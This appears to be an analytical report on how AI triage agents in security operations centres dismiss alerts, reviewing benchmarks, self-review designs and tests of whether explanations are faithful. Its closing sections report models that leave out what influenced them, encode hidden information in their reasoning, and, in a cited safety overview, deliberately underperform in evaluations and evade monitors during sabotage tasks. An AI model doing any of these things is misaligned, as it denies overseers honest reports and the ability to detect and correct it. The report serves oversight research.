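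Each dismissal would exist in four versions built from the same evidence:

- the bare verdict;
- a fluent paragraph without references;
- the same paragraph with links to the records it relies on;
- a structured record that separates supporting records, empty searches and gaps.

Each analyst would see a randomly chosen version of each case, and never the same case twice. Analysts would have their usual search tools and would either confirm each dismissal or reopen it, giving a reason. A reopening should count as a detected error only if the reason identifies the actual problem, since otherwise an analyst who reopened everything would get a perfect score.

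The wrong dismissals should also have different causes. In some, the cited record would be out of date. In others, the agent would have left out relevant events, or an intruder would be using a legitimate machine. Links might help greatly with an outdated record but not with an omission, and a single average would hide that difference.

The number of wrong dismissals determines how large the experiment has to be. Each version needs about 90 reviews of wrong dismissals to distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 70%, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Four versions need about 360 such reviews, so 36 analysts would be enough if each reviewed 40 dismissals, ten of them wrong. In practice the experiment would need somewhat more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

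If one dismissal in 225 is wrong, as in the earlier example, analysts would have to review 81,000 dismissals to produce the same 360 reviews of wrong ones. Researchers therefore have to include far more errors than a SOC would normally see, which may make analysts unusually suspicious. A SOC could partly correct for this by adding a few known errors to its routine reviews over several months.

Review time matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose analysts spend 20 minutes on each dismissal without an explanation and catch 80% of the errors they review, but spend four minutes with one and catch only 50%. With explanations, they could review 15 dismissals an hour instead of three. If errors were equally common in both sets, they would find about three times as many per hour, despite missing a larger share of those they reviewed. That would help a SOC with far more dismissals than it can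 review, but hurt one that checks every dismissal from its most important servers.

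## Benchmark evidence on how language-model agents dismiss attacks

An agent's reasons for dismissing an alert are easier to judge if we know what it did beforehand. Tsegai and colleagues recorded this for six designs of triage agent, using alerts whose causes they already knew. The five existing designs dismissed 40% to 70% of the alerts caused by attacks, often after searches that found nothing. The sixth, which the researchers built in response, dismissed 3%. But the test alerts were unusually easy to tell apart, and most of the improvement seems to come from a simpler part of the design than the one the paper emphasises.

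### How the benchmark works

The benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, uses a public set of logs in which other researchers had marked the attack events. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of these logs, in time order, into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. Its detection rules raised alerts, and all the events around each alert stayed searchable.

An alert counted as an attack alert if it matched a marked event and as benign if it didn't. The researchers hid these labels from the agents, which had to find their own evidence with the search tools described earlier.

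The test sample had 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from one attack campaign. The attacker guessed web addresses to find hidden pages (126 alerts), scanned a WordPress site for known flaws (94), scanned network services (3), and used a command that gives a user administrator rights (2).

### Five designs running on one model

All five existing designs used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with the same tools. They differed in how they organised the investigation.

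| Design | Method | Most tool calls allowed | Attack alerts missed (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own decision, then revises it | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 15 | 122 (54.2%) |
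| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Writes and answers questions that check its decision, then revises it | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct aren't in the paper, but they can be calculated from its other figures. Direct-Prompt was significantly more accurate than each of the other methods. The order of the others is less certain. Direct-Prompt also used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), at about 5,000 per alert. CoVe used about 33,000 and did worst.

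The designs often missed different alerts, and all five missed only 26 of the 225 attack alerts. A SOC that ran all five and escalated every alert that at least one of them escalated would have caught the other 199, or 88%. It would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts, so people would have had to read 27% of the queue.

### When a search returned nothing

ReAct found no records for 70 of the attack alerts, and it dismissed 69 of those (98.6%). When at least one search returned something, it dismissed 30.3%. The same pattern appeared in Self-Refine (96.2% against 37.6%) and, less strongly, in Direct-Prompt (80.0% against 27.6%). ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two had.

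Across the five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. These dismissals were right about 82% of the time, which matches the share of all alerts that were harmless. The agents dismissed an alert after finding no records in 18.3% of their investigations of harmless alerts and 18.8% of those of attack alerts. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so a dismissal of this kind gave a reviewer practically no information about whether the alert was harmless. Dismissals that followed at least one record were right about 91% of the time, based on the paper's overall scores.

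The association doesn't prove that empty searches caused the dismissals. Some alerts may be harder, so that the agent neither finds related records nor recognises the attack. An agent that already thinks an alert is trivial may also search carelessly. Tsegai and colleagues treat the harmless alerts as a control, because the dismissal rate for those alerts differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between searches that found something and searches that didn't. This is weak evidence that empty searches cause dismissals, since the agents dismissed nearly all harmless alerts anyway and the rate had little room to rise.

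A better test would be to make the search tool return nothing for randomly chosen alerts and see whether dismissals increased. Nobody seems to have done this for security alerts, but Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on ordinary questions in *When Absence Is Evidence*. They wrote 2,500 pairs with identical questions and listed facts, varying only the completeness of the source. One example asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. The model receives a list of titles without the phrase, described as either the full official index or the top 20 results of a keyword search. The right answer is "no" in the first case and "unknown" in the second.

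With no special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" in 41% of the cases where it should have said "unknown", Qwen3.5-9B in 37% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. When the researchers stated the rule explicitly, these figures fell to 13%, 27% and 45%. The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that it was incomplete, as a triage agent must with a log search. The tests did not involve GPT-4.1 or security alerts, but they show that several newer models treat an incomplete search as proof of absence.

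Of the five designs' 602 wrong dismissals, 391 came after at least one search had returned records, so empty searches also don't account for most of the mistakes. If ReAct had dismissed the 70 attack alerts without records at the same rate as the other attack alerts, it would still have missed about 68 of all 225.

The agents didn't gather more evidence before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. The number of tool calls differed by at most 25%, and four of the five designs made fewer successful searches before dismissals. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Some of the difference may come from the alerts, because a routine login may leave fewer related records than a scan. But an average of 0.92 means that many dismissals came after at most one successful search.

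### Agents that review their own decisions

The agent became less accurate with both Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), which try to reduce errors by having it check its verdict before closing the alert.

| | Self-Refine | CoVe |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed on review | 95 | 157 |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 16 | 25 |
| Correct verdicts spoiled | 79 | 132 |
| F1 score before review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
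| F1 score after review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

Self-Refine's review mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. CoVe's review was more dangerous because it cut the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67. A SOC that added it as a safeguard would have lost 54 attack alerts that the agent had already decided to escalate.

In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine reached a different conclusion by rereading the same material, without retrieving any new records. A reviewer who sees "verified" on such a dismissal should therefore check what the agent looked at the second time.

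Self-review can help in other settings. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and found that revision corrected some answers and spoiled others. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points on a set of maths problems, even though revision spoiled 19.1% of its initially correct answers. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports gains over ordinary prompting, most consistently on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. Triage decisions are hard to verify when the agent's evidence lacks the deciding fact, because rereading that evidence can't supply it.

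In the experiment by Min and colleagues, a second pass changed which mistakes the models made. Qwen3.5-9B's rate of unjustified "no" answers fell from 27% to 9%, but its rate of "unknown" answers when the evidence was complete rose from 13% to 42%. Gemma-4-12B gave more unjustified "no" answers after the second pass. Anyone who adds a review step to a triage agent would need to measure its effect on dismissals and escalations separately, and do so again after changing the model.

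### AIDA: a challenge and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to avoid these failures. It divides the work among three language-model roles and one ordinary program, which share an investigation ledger. The ledger is a running record to which the system can add entries but whose existing entries it cannot overwrite. An alert goes through these steps:

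1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
2. The Executor, which contains no language model, runs each search. It enters the result in the ledger as records found, a search that ran but matched nothing, or a search that failed.
3. The Strategist commits to a thesis, which is a proposed verdict that cites ledger entries. If it has used all five searches, it must propose a verdict from what it has.
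4. The Adversary, working in a separate context, sees the thesis and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks whether the cited facts are in the ledger and looks for contradictions or for specific evidence that is missing.
5. The Judge weighs the thesis and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides or orders another round and names what to look for, up to a limit of three rounds.

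The Executor's three types of entry matter for explanation because a written account can easily confuse a search that failed with one that ran and found nothing. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposal for specifying what business agents must do, makes a similar distinction and adds a fourth status for out-of-date records. Under its rules, an agent that lacks required evidence must withhold its conclusion or escalate, and must name what is missing. Whether an empty result counts as a real negative depends on how completely the source covers the question.

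AIDA's rule for dismissal is less strict. As the paper describes it, the Judge may dismiss an alert if there is affirmative evidence that it is benign or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it. In the Judge's actual instructions, printed in the appendix, the second condition is instead that the alert's own contents show no sign of attack tools, scanning or unusual behaviour. Under these instructions, a lack of other suspicious events is not enough by itself. However, an attacker who signs in with a stolen password could produce an alert with ordinary contents, which the Judge could then dismiss. Requiring a complete investigation might prevent this.

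AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) among the 1,247 alerts. It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the existing designs. A perfect system would have sent 18.0%, because that is the share of alerts that came from the attack. Only 12 of AIDA's escalations were unnecessary.

AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. At the Illinois centre's alert volume, it would cost roughly $1,500 a day.

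### The mail-login alert

One case in the paper shows how the roles work. The alert reported that a user had successfully logged in to a mail server from an address inside the network, and the login was harmless.

The Strategist proposed escalating the alert, with a stated confidence of 0.95. It had found seven successful logins to the account from that address within three minutes, which its output described as too fast for a person and looking like a script. Nothing it had retrieved established a benign explanation.

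The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network. It argued that repeated logins from one internal address were consistent with a mail program reconnecting. The Judge agreed and dismissed the alert, writing that there was no concrete evidence of an attack and that the login history was complete enough to close the case.

The verdict was right, and a reviewer could check every fact in the justification against the ledger. But the reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the Adversary suggested the mail program and no record showed that one was running. An intruder who controlled the user's computer and knew the password would leave the same seven logins. A stronger justification would include evidence that the address belonged to the user's own computer and that its mail program normally reconnected in this way. Tsegai and colleagues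 acknowledge that some alerts stay ambiguous without such local facts, and suggest adding tools that look up account roles, what machines are used for, and approved maintenance.

AIDA received full credit for this case because the benchmark scored only the verdicts. None of the 433 mail login alerts in the sample came from the attack, so an agent could have dismissed them all with the words "looks routine" and received the same credit. The researchers didn't have analysts use the ledger, so it is unknown whether a reader would notice that nobody had confirmed the mail program. They leave the ledger's effect on review time and overruled decisions to future work.

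### Which part of AIDA made the difference

The paper emphasises the independent challenge and the separate judge. Its own figures suggest that neither was responsible for the drop in missed attacks.

With GPT-4.1, the Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, all of them harmless alerts that the Strategist had proposed escalating, as in the mail-login case. The Judge never turned a dismissal into an escalation, so the Strategist's proposals missed the same seven attack alerts as the final verdicts. The challenge and the judgment reduced needless escalations from 43 to 12. Every GPT-4.1 investigation finished in the first round, so the Judge never ordered another.

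The researchers also tested removing roles one at a time on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The counts below follow from their reported scores.

| Roles present | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | Needless escalations (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
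| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Only removing the Judge made a statistically clear difference to the F1 score, which fell from 0.952 to 0.895. The drop came from more needless escalations after the Adversary took over the final decision. The version without an Adversary missed two fewer attack alerts than the full system and cost less than half as much. Two alerts are far too few to show that it is better, but based on this table, a SOC that cares mainly about missed attacks would have little reason to pay for the Adversary.

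The Strategist alone did far better than any of the five existing designs had on the full sample, at a cost close to Direct-Prompt's. Its instructions may explain much of this. The researchers told it to treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and to try other search terms when the first ones find little. They also told it that, for scans, the alert's own contents may be the only sign of an attack. They adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. The paper doesn't print the existing designs' instructions, so readers can't tell whether Direct-Prompt received similar advice. Rerunning Direct-Prompt with the Strategist's instructions would be an inexpensive way to test how much they matter.

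AIDA found at least one record for every attack alert. The other designs often found none with the same tools, so their searches had evidently missed records that existed. AIDA also made more than twice as many tool calls before a dismissal as before an escalation (4.79 against 2.27), but part of that gap may be because the dismissed and escalated alerts were mostly of different types.

Empty search results were still associated with wrong dismissals. Only ten of AIDA's attack investigations included an empty search, but four of those ten ended in a wrong dismissal, compared with three of the other 215.

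### A test that two rules could pass

All of these figures warrant caution because nearly every attack alert in the sample came from one of two detection rules, and no harmless alert came from either.

| What the detection rule reports | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| A web server answered a request with an error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated errors of this kind from one source | 33 | 0 |
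| A successful mail-server login | 0 | 433 |
| A generic network-monitor event | 0 | 275 |
| The start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| An antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

A filter that escalated everything from the first two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, with no needless escalations. Nobody could have known this without seeing the labels, and the filter would do badly on a network where broken links cause the same errors. But an agent that had simply become more suspicious of web errors in general would also score very well on this sample, without weighing evidence about individual alerts. Outside the two kinds of web scanning there were only five attack alerts, and AIDA missed four of them, including one of the two in which the attacker obtained administrator rights.

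All 225 attack alerts also came from the same campaign. Direct-Prompt escalated 134 of them, so an analyst would very probably have discovered the attack despite the 40.4% miss rate. The rate is more worrying for an intrusion that produces only two or three alerts, but the sample provides little evidence about such intrusions.

Attacks made up 18% of the sample but only 0.01% of the alerts at the Illinois centre. If AIDA had the same error rates on that centre's 14,000 daily alerts, it would escalate about 160 harmless alerts a day along with the one or two from attacks. Nine people could perhaps review that many, but most of the alerts they read would be false alarms, compared with 5% in the benchmark.

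Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on a second scenario from the same collection of logs. The scenario had 337 alerts, 20 of them from attacks. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and needlessly escalated two harmless alerts. For the attack alert it missed, the Strategist had searched for a web address that appeared only once in the attacker's sweep, so the search returned only the original alert. All three roles then agreed to dismiss that alert. The Adversary and the Judge work from the same evidence, although they can interpret it independently, and neither identified the search as too narrow.

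### Other models

AIDA's results depend heavily on the model that runs it. On the 300-alert subset, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, missing four of the 54 attack alerts. Gemma4 31B missed none but needlessly escalated 31 alerts. GPT-OSS 120B missed 21, about the same rate as Direct-Prompt with GPT-4.1, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 49. A SOC that adopted the design with a different model would have to fully retest it.

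GPT-4.1 was well behind the leading models by the time the paper appeared in October 2026, and by early December no one seems to have replicated the work on newer models. Several related tests help show which of the problems might persist.

Newer models can analyse network traffic fairly well when given the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave agents files from known attacks and asked what the attacker had done. On network cases of medium difficulty, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered an average of 86% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 85%. All of these cases involved attacks, so the scores don't show how often either model would dismiss an attack. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a partly fixed procedure for retrieving logs. Using this procedure, GPT-5-mini judged every case correctly. The attacks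 were simple, such as repeated password guessing, and the paper presents the work as a proof of concept.

Finding the evidence unaided is much harder. In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents had to reconstruct multi-step intrusions from logs, starting with three leads, two of them false. On average, eleven models retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could establish, and their reports cited enough for only 25.0%. An agent's failure to find something therefore often reflects the agent's limits rather than a lack of evidence, and its report may leave out much of what it did find. In another benchmark, from the security company Simbian, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 46% against a pass mark of 50%, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*. Every model missed entire categories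 of attack. Both benchmarks involve longer investigations than triage, so the percentages don't translate into missed-attack rates.

Wei and colleagues provide some evidence for dividing the work among several agents. Their system, which escalates an alert if any of its specialised agents does, scored 0.78 on identifying alerts that needed action, against 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. They don't report a missed-attack rate. They do report a "false-positive rate" of 14.2%, but they define it over alerts that the system wrongly judged to need no action. If that definition is accurate, the figure measures wrong dismissals, which are more worrying than the false alarms its name suggests.

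Current models also have a habit of stopping too early. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested agents on business tasks such as refunds and record changes. In 175 cases, the right outcome was to take no action, but the agent first had to investigate to establish why. Claude Opus 5 stopped before completing that investigation in 35% to 37% of these cases, depending on the software that ran it, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30% to 35%. These agents reached the right outcome without the evidence to justify it, much as a triage agent does when it closes a harmless alert after a careless search.

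Lin and colleagues also made one decisive record unavailable and tested whether three other models would still take an action that depended on it. The models did so in about half of the cases. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect on any of the three. AIDA's instructions contain a similar warning about empty searches, and its developers could enforce it more reliably by having the software block a dismissal when the ledger shows that a required search failed or found nothing.

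## How to test an explanation

A benchmark that scores only verdicts, like the one from Tsegai and colleagues, can't show whether an explanation is sound. Checking that requires separate tests, and the five below are ordered from easiest to hardest.

| Test | What a pass shows | Who runs it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | The agent retrieved the records it cites | Software, on every dismissal | Whether the records bear out its claims |
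| Support check | The records bear out the claims | Software, with a person or a language model | Whether the claims only repeat the alert |
| Novelty check | The explanation adds evidence to the alert | An engineer who has investigated the same alert | Whether that evidence influenced the verdict |
| Removal test | The cited record influenced the verdict | Software, with many repeated runs | Whether the record was good grounds for dismissal |
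| Reader test | Reviewers catch wrong dismissals with its help | Analysts, on dismissals with known errors | Whether they would catch other kinds of error |

The tests are ordered by how much effort they take, and a dismissal can fail one that takes little effort but pass one that takes more. For example, if an agent misreads an asset entry and closes the alert as a result, the dismissal fails the support check but passes the removal test.

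### Do the cited records exist?

Software can run this check on every dismissal if the system stores its citations in machine-readable form. For each cited record, the program should:

1. find the record in its source, or in the copy that the system saved;
2. confirm from the search history that the agent retrieved it before reaching a verdict;
3. confirm that it concerns the right machine, account and time;
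4. compare any value quoted in the explanation with the value in the record.

Lin and colleagues automated similar checks for agents that carry out business tasks. Their Evidence Ledger ties each fact to the tool result it came from and to the item it describes. If an agent needs the amount of one charge and reads $49.99 from another, the fact doesn't count, even if both charges are for $49.99. In a SOC, under the same rule, an asset entry for 10.20.4.51 couldn't justify dismissing an alert about 10.20.4.15, even if both machines are scanners.

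Confirming that the agent searched in the right place isn't enough. When Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable, agents still acted in 66 runs, and in 65 of those they had called the tool that should have returned the record. A program that checked only for the call would have passed those 65 runs.

An explanation may also cite a search that found nothing. The program can repeat that search and then run a control query that should return something, such as any event from the same machine on the same day. If the control query also returns nothing, the original search doesn't count as evidence.

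### Do the records support the claims?

This check works best when the checker splits the explanation into single statements, compares each with the record it cites, and marks it as supported, contradicted or not settled. It helps to hide the verdict and the rest of the explanation, which could make a weak claim look stronger. Software can compare addresses and times, but a person or a language model has to judge a statement such as "this is consistent with routine maintenance".

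Even the mechanical comparisons need care. Suppose the agent claims that all 15 scanner alerts fall within the scheduled hours of 01:00 to 05:00. If the schedule uses local time and the firewall logs use UTC, then during summer in central Europe an alert logged at 04:58 fired at 06:58 local time, nearly two hours after the scan should have ended.

Once each claim has passed, the checker should assume they are all true and ask whether a real attack could have left the same records. The claim that the guest in the Finance group had no administrator rights was true, but it fails this step.

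### Does the explanation add anything to the alert?

The explanation "The firewall log shows port scanning from 10.20.4.15" cites a real record accurately, but it only repeats what triggered the alert. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "alert parroting". It presents an Amazon Web Services benchmark of 794 cases that measures how much an agent finds out for itself.

They took 129 patterns from anonymised incident records and replayed them in controlled cloud environments, so the agent had authentic logs to search. A language model generated variations on each pattern, and security engineers rejected about 15% of these because they were unrealistic or had too little evidence. Of the final cases, 475 are attacks and 319 are harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as administrators' work or storage a company deliberately made public. For each case, the engineers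 listed the findings that a thorough investigation should produce.

A finding counts as novel if it meets three criteria:

- it was not in the alert;
- it is independent evidence of security activity or of its absence;
- the agent had to query a tool to discover it, and didn't just reword the alert.

Let N be the set of novel findings in the agent's report and N* the set on the engineers' list. The benchmark then measures

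novel-finding recall = |N ∩ N*| / |N*|,

which is the share of the expected findings that the agent reported. Suppose the engineers' list for the scanner alert contained the asset entry, the scan schedule, the approved targets and the scanner's own job log. A dismissal that mentioned only the asset entry and the schedule would have a recall of 50%.

Software uses ROUGE-L to decide whether two findings match. ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Begimher and colleagues count two findings as a match if they score above 0.42, the threshold whose results agreed most often with human judgments (91.3% of the time). They chose ROUGE-L over a language model because annotators often disagreed with the model's matches.

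ROUGE-L takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't account for meaning. The usual formula divides twice the number of shared words by the total length of both texts, so "10.20.4.15 is the registered Nessus server" and "10.20.4.15 is not the registered Nessus server" score 12/13, or 0.92, and count as a match. "The source is the vulnerability team's scanner" is a fair paraphrase of the first statement, but it scores 4/13, or 0.31, and doesn't match. Explanations of dismissals often depend on a "no" or a "not", so a SOC that copies this method should have a person check the matches that contain one.

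Begimher and colleagues tested their own agent and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Measure | Agent | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 97.1% (461 of 475) | 85–90% |
| False alarms rejected | 73.4% (234 of 319) | 70–80% |
| Novel findings per attack case | 5.67 | not reported |
| Novel-finding coverage on attack cases | 41.9% | not reported |

The human figures are estimates from SOC operations, not results on the same cases. The overall coverage figure is also doubtful because it equals the highest of the figures for the four attack types, which range from 18.0% to 41.9%. An average weighted by the number of cases would be about 34%. By either figure, the agent missed more than half of what the engineers expected it to find.

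The paper combines the detection rate D and the rejection rate R into one score meant to give detection nine times the weight of rejection. The printed formula, 10DR/(9D + R), instead gives most of the weight to rejecting false alarms and comes to about 0.75. The standard F-score with the intended weighting is 10DR/(9R + D), which comes to about 0.94, close to the reported 0.942. The standard formula also reproduces the paper's human baseline of 0.86, so the printed one probably swaps the two rates by mistake.

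### A judge that assumes no attack

Begimher and colleagues also check whether each investigation's evidence supports its verdict. Their judge assumes that no security activity occurred unless the investigation provides concrete evidence that it did. This sets a demanding standard for escalations but not for dismissals, which already match the assumption. An agent that closes an alert after one careless search therefore needs no further evidence to support its verdict.

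The benchmark could have tested dismissals properly, because its definition of a novel finding includes evidence of absence and every harmless case contains clear evidence of benign intent. But the published results on novel findings cover only the attack cases. They don't show how many of the 234 correct dismissals relied on the benign evidence and how many followed a search that found nothing. They also don't show what the agent wrote about the 14 attacks it dismissed (5.6% of its 248 dismissals).

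The false-alarm results are hard to interpret without that information. The agent rejected 82.7% of the false alarms about misconfigured systems but only 47.8% of those about malicious files. It could search only the log of cloud account activity, which doesn't show programs or files on individual machines. Escalating a file alert may have been the right response to missing evidence, although the benchmark counts it as an error. The rates for the four types also imply about 219 rejections in total, or 69%, rather than the reported 234.

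A judge of dismissals should assume that an attack caused the alert and require records that explain the activity another way. Some correct dismissals would fail this test, for example when no log exists that could settle the matter, but a person should see those alerts anyway.

### Did the stated reason determine the verdict?

A rationalisation can pass every check so far, because its citations may all be accurate. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls such citations "right for the wrong reason", because the model already has an answer and finds a document that agrees with it.

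To detect this, the removal test measures the effect of a cited record as

P(dismiss | all evidence) − P(dismiss | evidence without the cited record).

In *ERASER* (2019), DeYoung, Jain and colleagues applied the same subtraction to text classifiers and called it comprehensiveness. They deleted the words a model had given as its reason and measured how far the probability of its original answer fell. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states explicitly that the comparison uses the original answer, which is "dismiss" for a dismissed alert, even if the deletion changes the model's answer.

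A classifier outputs a probability, but a triage agent outputs only a verdict, and it may reach a different one on the next run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness. A practical procedure would be:

1. Save a copy of the logs and databases as they were when the alert arrived.
2. Run the agent on the alert 100 times with everything available, and record the share of runs that end in dismissal.
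3. Hide the cited record from every tool that could return it, and run the agent another 100 times.
4. As a control, hide an unrelated record of the same kind and run the agent 100 times more.

Suppose the agent dismisses the scanner alert in 92 of 100 runs when it has all the evidence, and in 35 of 100 when the asset entry is removed. The entry's effect is 0.57, with a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.68, so it almost certainly mattered. But the agent still dismissed the alert in about a third of the runs without the entry, and the tester should read what it wrote in those runs.

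If the share instead falls from 0.92 to 0.90, the effect is 0.02, with an interval of about −0.06 to 0.10. This suggests the agent cited the entry without relying on it. With only 20 runs in each condition, the interval would be about −0.16 to 0.20, which is too wide to support any conclusion. At AIDA's cost of about 11 cents per alert, the full procedure would cost about $33, so a SOC would have to limit it to a sample of dismissals.

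Lin and colleagues ran a removal test on real agents by withholding a record, although they measured actions rather than dismissals. Across three models, hiding the record reduced the chance that the agent would act by 37 to 45 percentage points, so the record clearly influenced the agents.

### How the removal test can mislead

Redundant evidence can mask a record's influence, as it can with counterfactuals, so the tester should also hide the asset entry and the scan schedule together. If the dismissal rate stays near 0.90 when only one is hidden but falls to 0.30 when both are, the two records influenced the decision. DeYoung and colleagues also propose a measure called sufficiency, which shows whether the cited evidence is enough on its own. If the agent usually dismisses the alert when given only the asset entry, and usually escalates it when given neither record, the entry influences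 the decision.

If a tester removes a record and reruns the investigation, an agent that can search may find a substitute. *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) describes this in an agent that examines images. When the researchers masked the region the agent's tool had picked out, the tool picked another and the score didn't drop. But when they masked the evidence the agent had chosen to act on, its predictions became significantly worse. For a triage agent, the tester can rerun only the final decision, using the original search results minus one record. This isolates the record's effect on that decision, while rerunning the whole investigation shows whether the agent could have reached the same decision without it.

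Unnatural inputs can produce the opposite error. A machine that scans the network every Tuesday but has no asset entry might look like a device an intruder has plugged in. If the agent escalates for that reason, the dismissal rate falls even if the original entry played no part in the verdict. The tester could instead replace the entry with an ordinary one for a file server, but this is a stronger intervention than deleting it. In the tasks where Lin and colleagues could contradict a record rather than withhold it, the chance of action fell by 55 to 70 percentage points.

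Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show why the control runs are necessary. They copied four words from a model's answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. With a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the citation moved for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia.

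Another version of the experiment added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage again 79% to 90% of the time with the added words and every time without them, so the words did not increase the citation rate.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful. Rewarding a triage agent for correct verdicts may therefore not make its explanations more faithful.

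### Predicting the next verdict

A different kind of test avoids editing the alert at all. If an explanation describes how the agent decides, a reader who has seen it should be better at predicting the agent's verdict on a similar alert. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this as

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

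If readers predict 80% of verdicts correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the result is 0.06/0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement.

Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and moral dilemmas. Other language models served as the readers. The researchers paired real cases that differed in no more than two features, because an earlier method of editing cases had produced patients with medically inconsistent details. The explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanation helped readers more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

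But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

None of the cases involved security alerts, but the method is easy to apply to them. An explanation that cites a Tuesday scan schedule implies that the agent would escalate the same scan on a Thursday. If the SOC's archive contains a Thursday scan that the agent also dismissed, the explanation is misleading.

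### Whether models disclose what influenced them

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. For a SOC to learn from this text why an agent dismissed an alert, the text would need to include what influenced the decision. Researchers have tested whether it does by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. They select the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

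The best-known version is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. This matters for triage because reviewers usually see only the final justification.

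A SOC could run its own version by adding a note such as "a colleague closed a similar alert yesterday" to alerts that its agent normally escalates. The tester would then count how many of the agent's justifications for dismissing these alerts mention the note. A low count wouldn't prove the justifications unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and a justification that omits the colleague's note may still describe the other evidence accurately.

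Constructing reasons after the fact is one way written reasoning can be unfaithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two more. A model may need to write the steps to reach its answer even though the words don't reflect the computation, or it may encode information in its choice of words that a reader can't see. No single test detects all three problems. Researchers alter the steps to look for words that don't reflect the computation, and paraphrase them to look for hidden information. In both cases, they check how the model's performance changes.

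Chains of thought may be getting less useful as evidence. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour was harder to detect by reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

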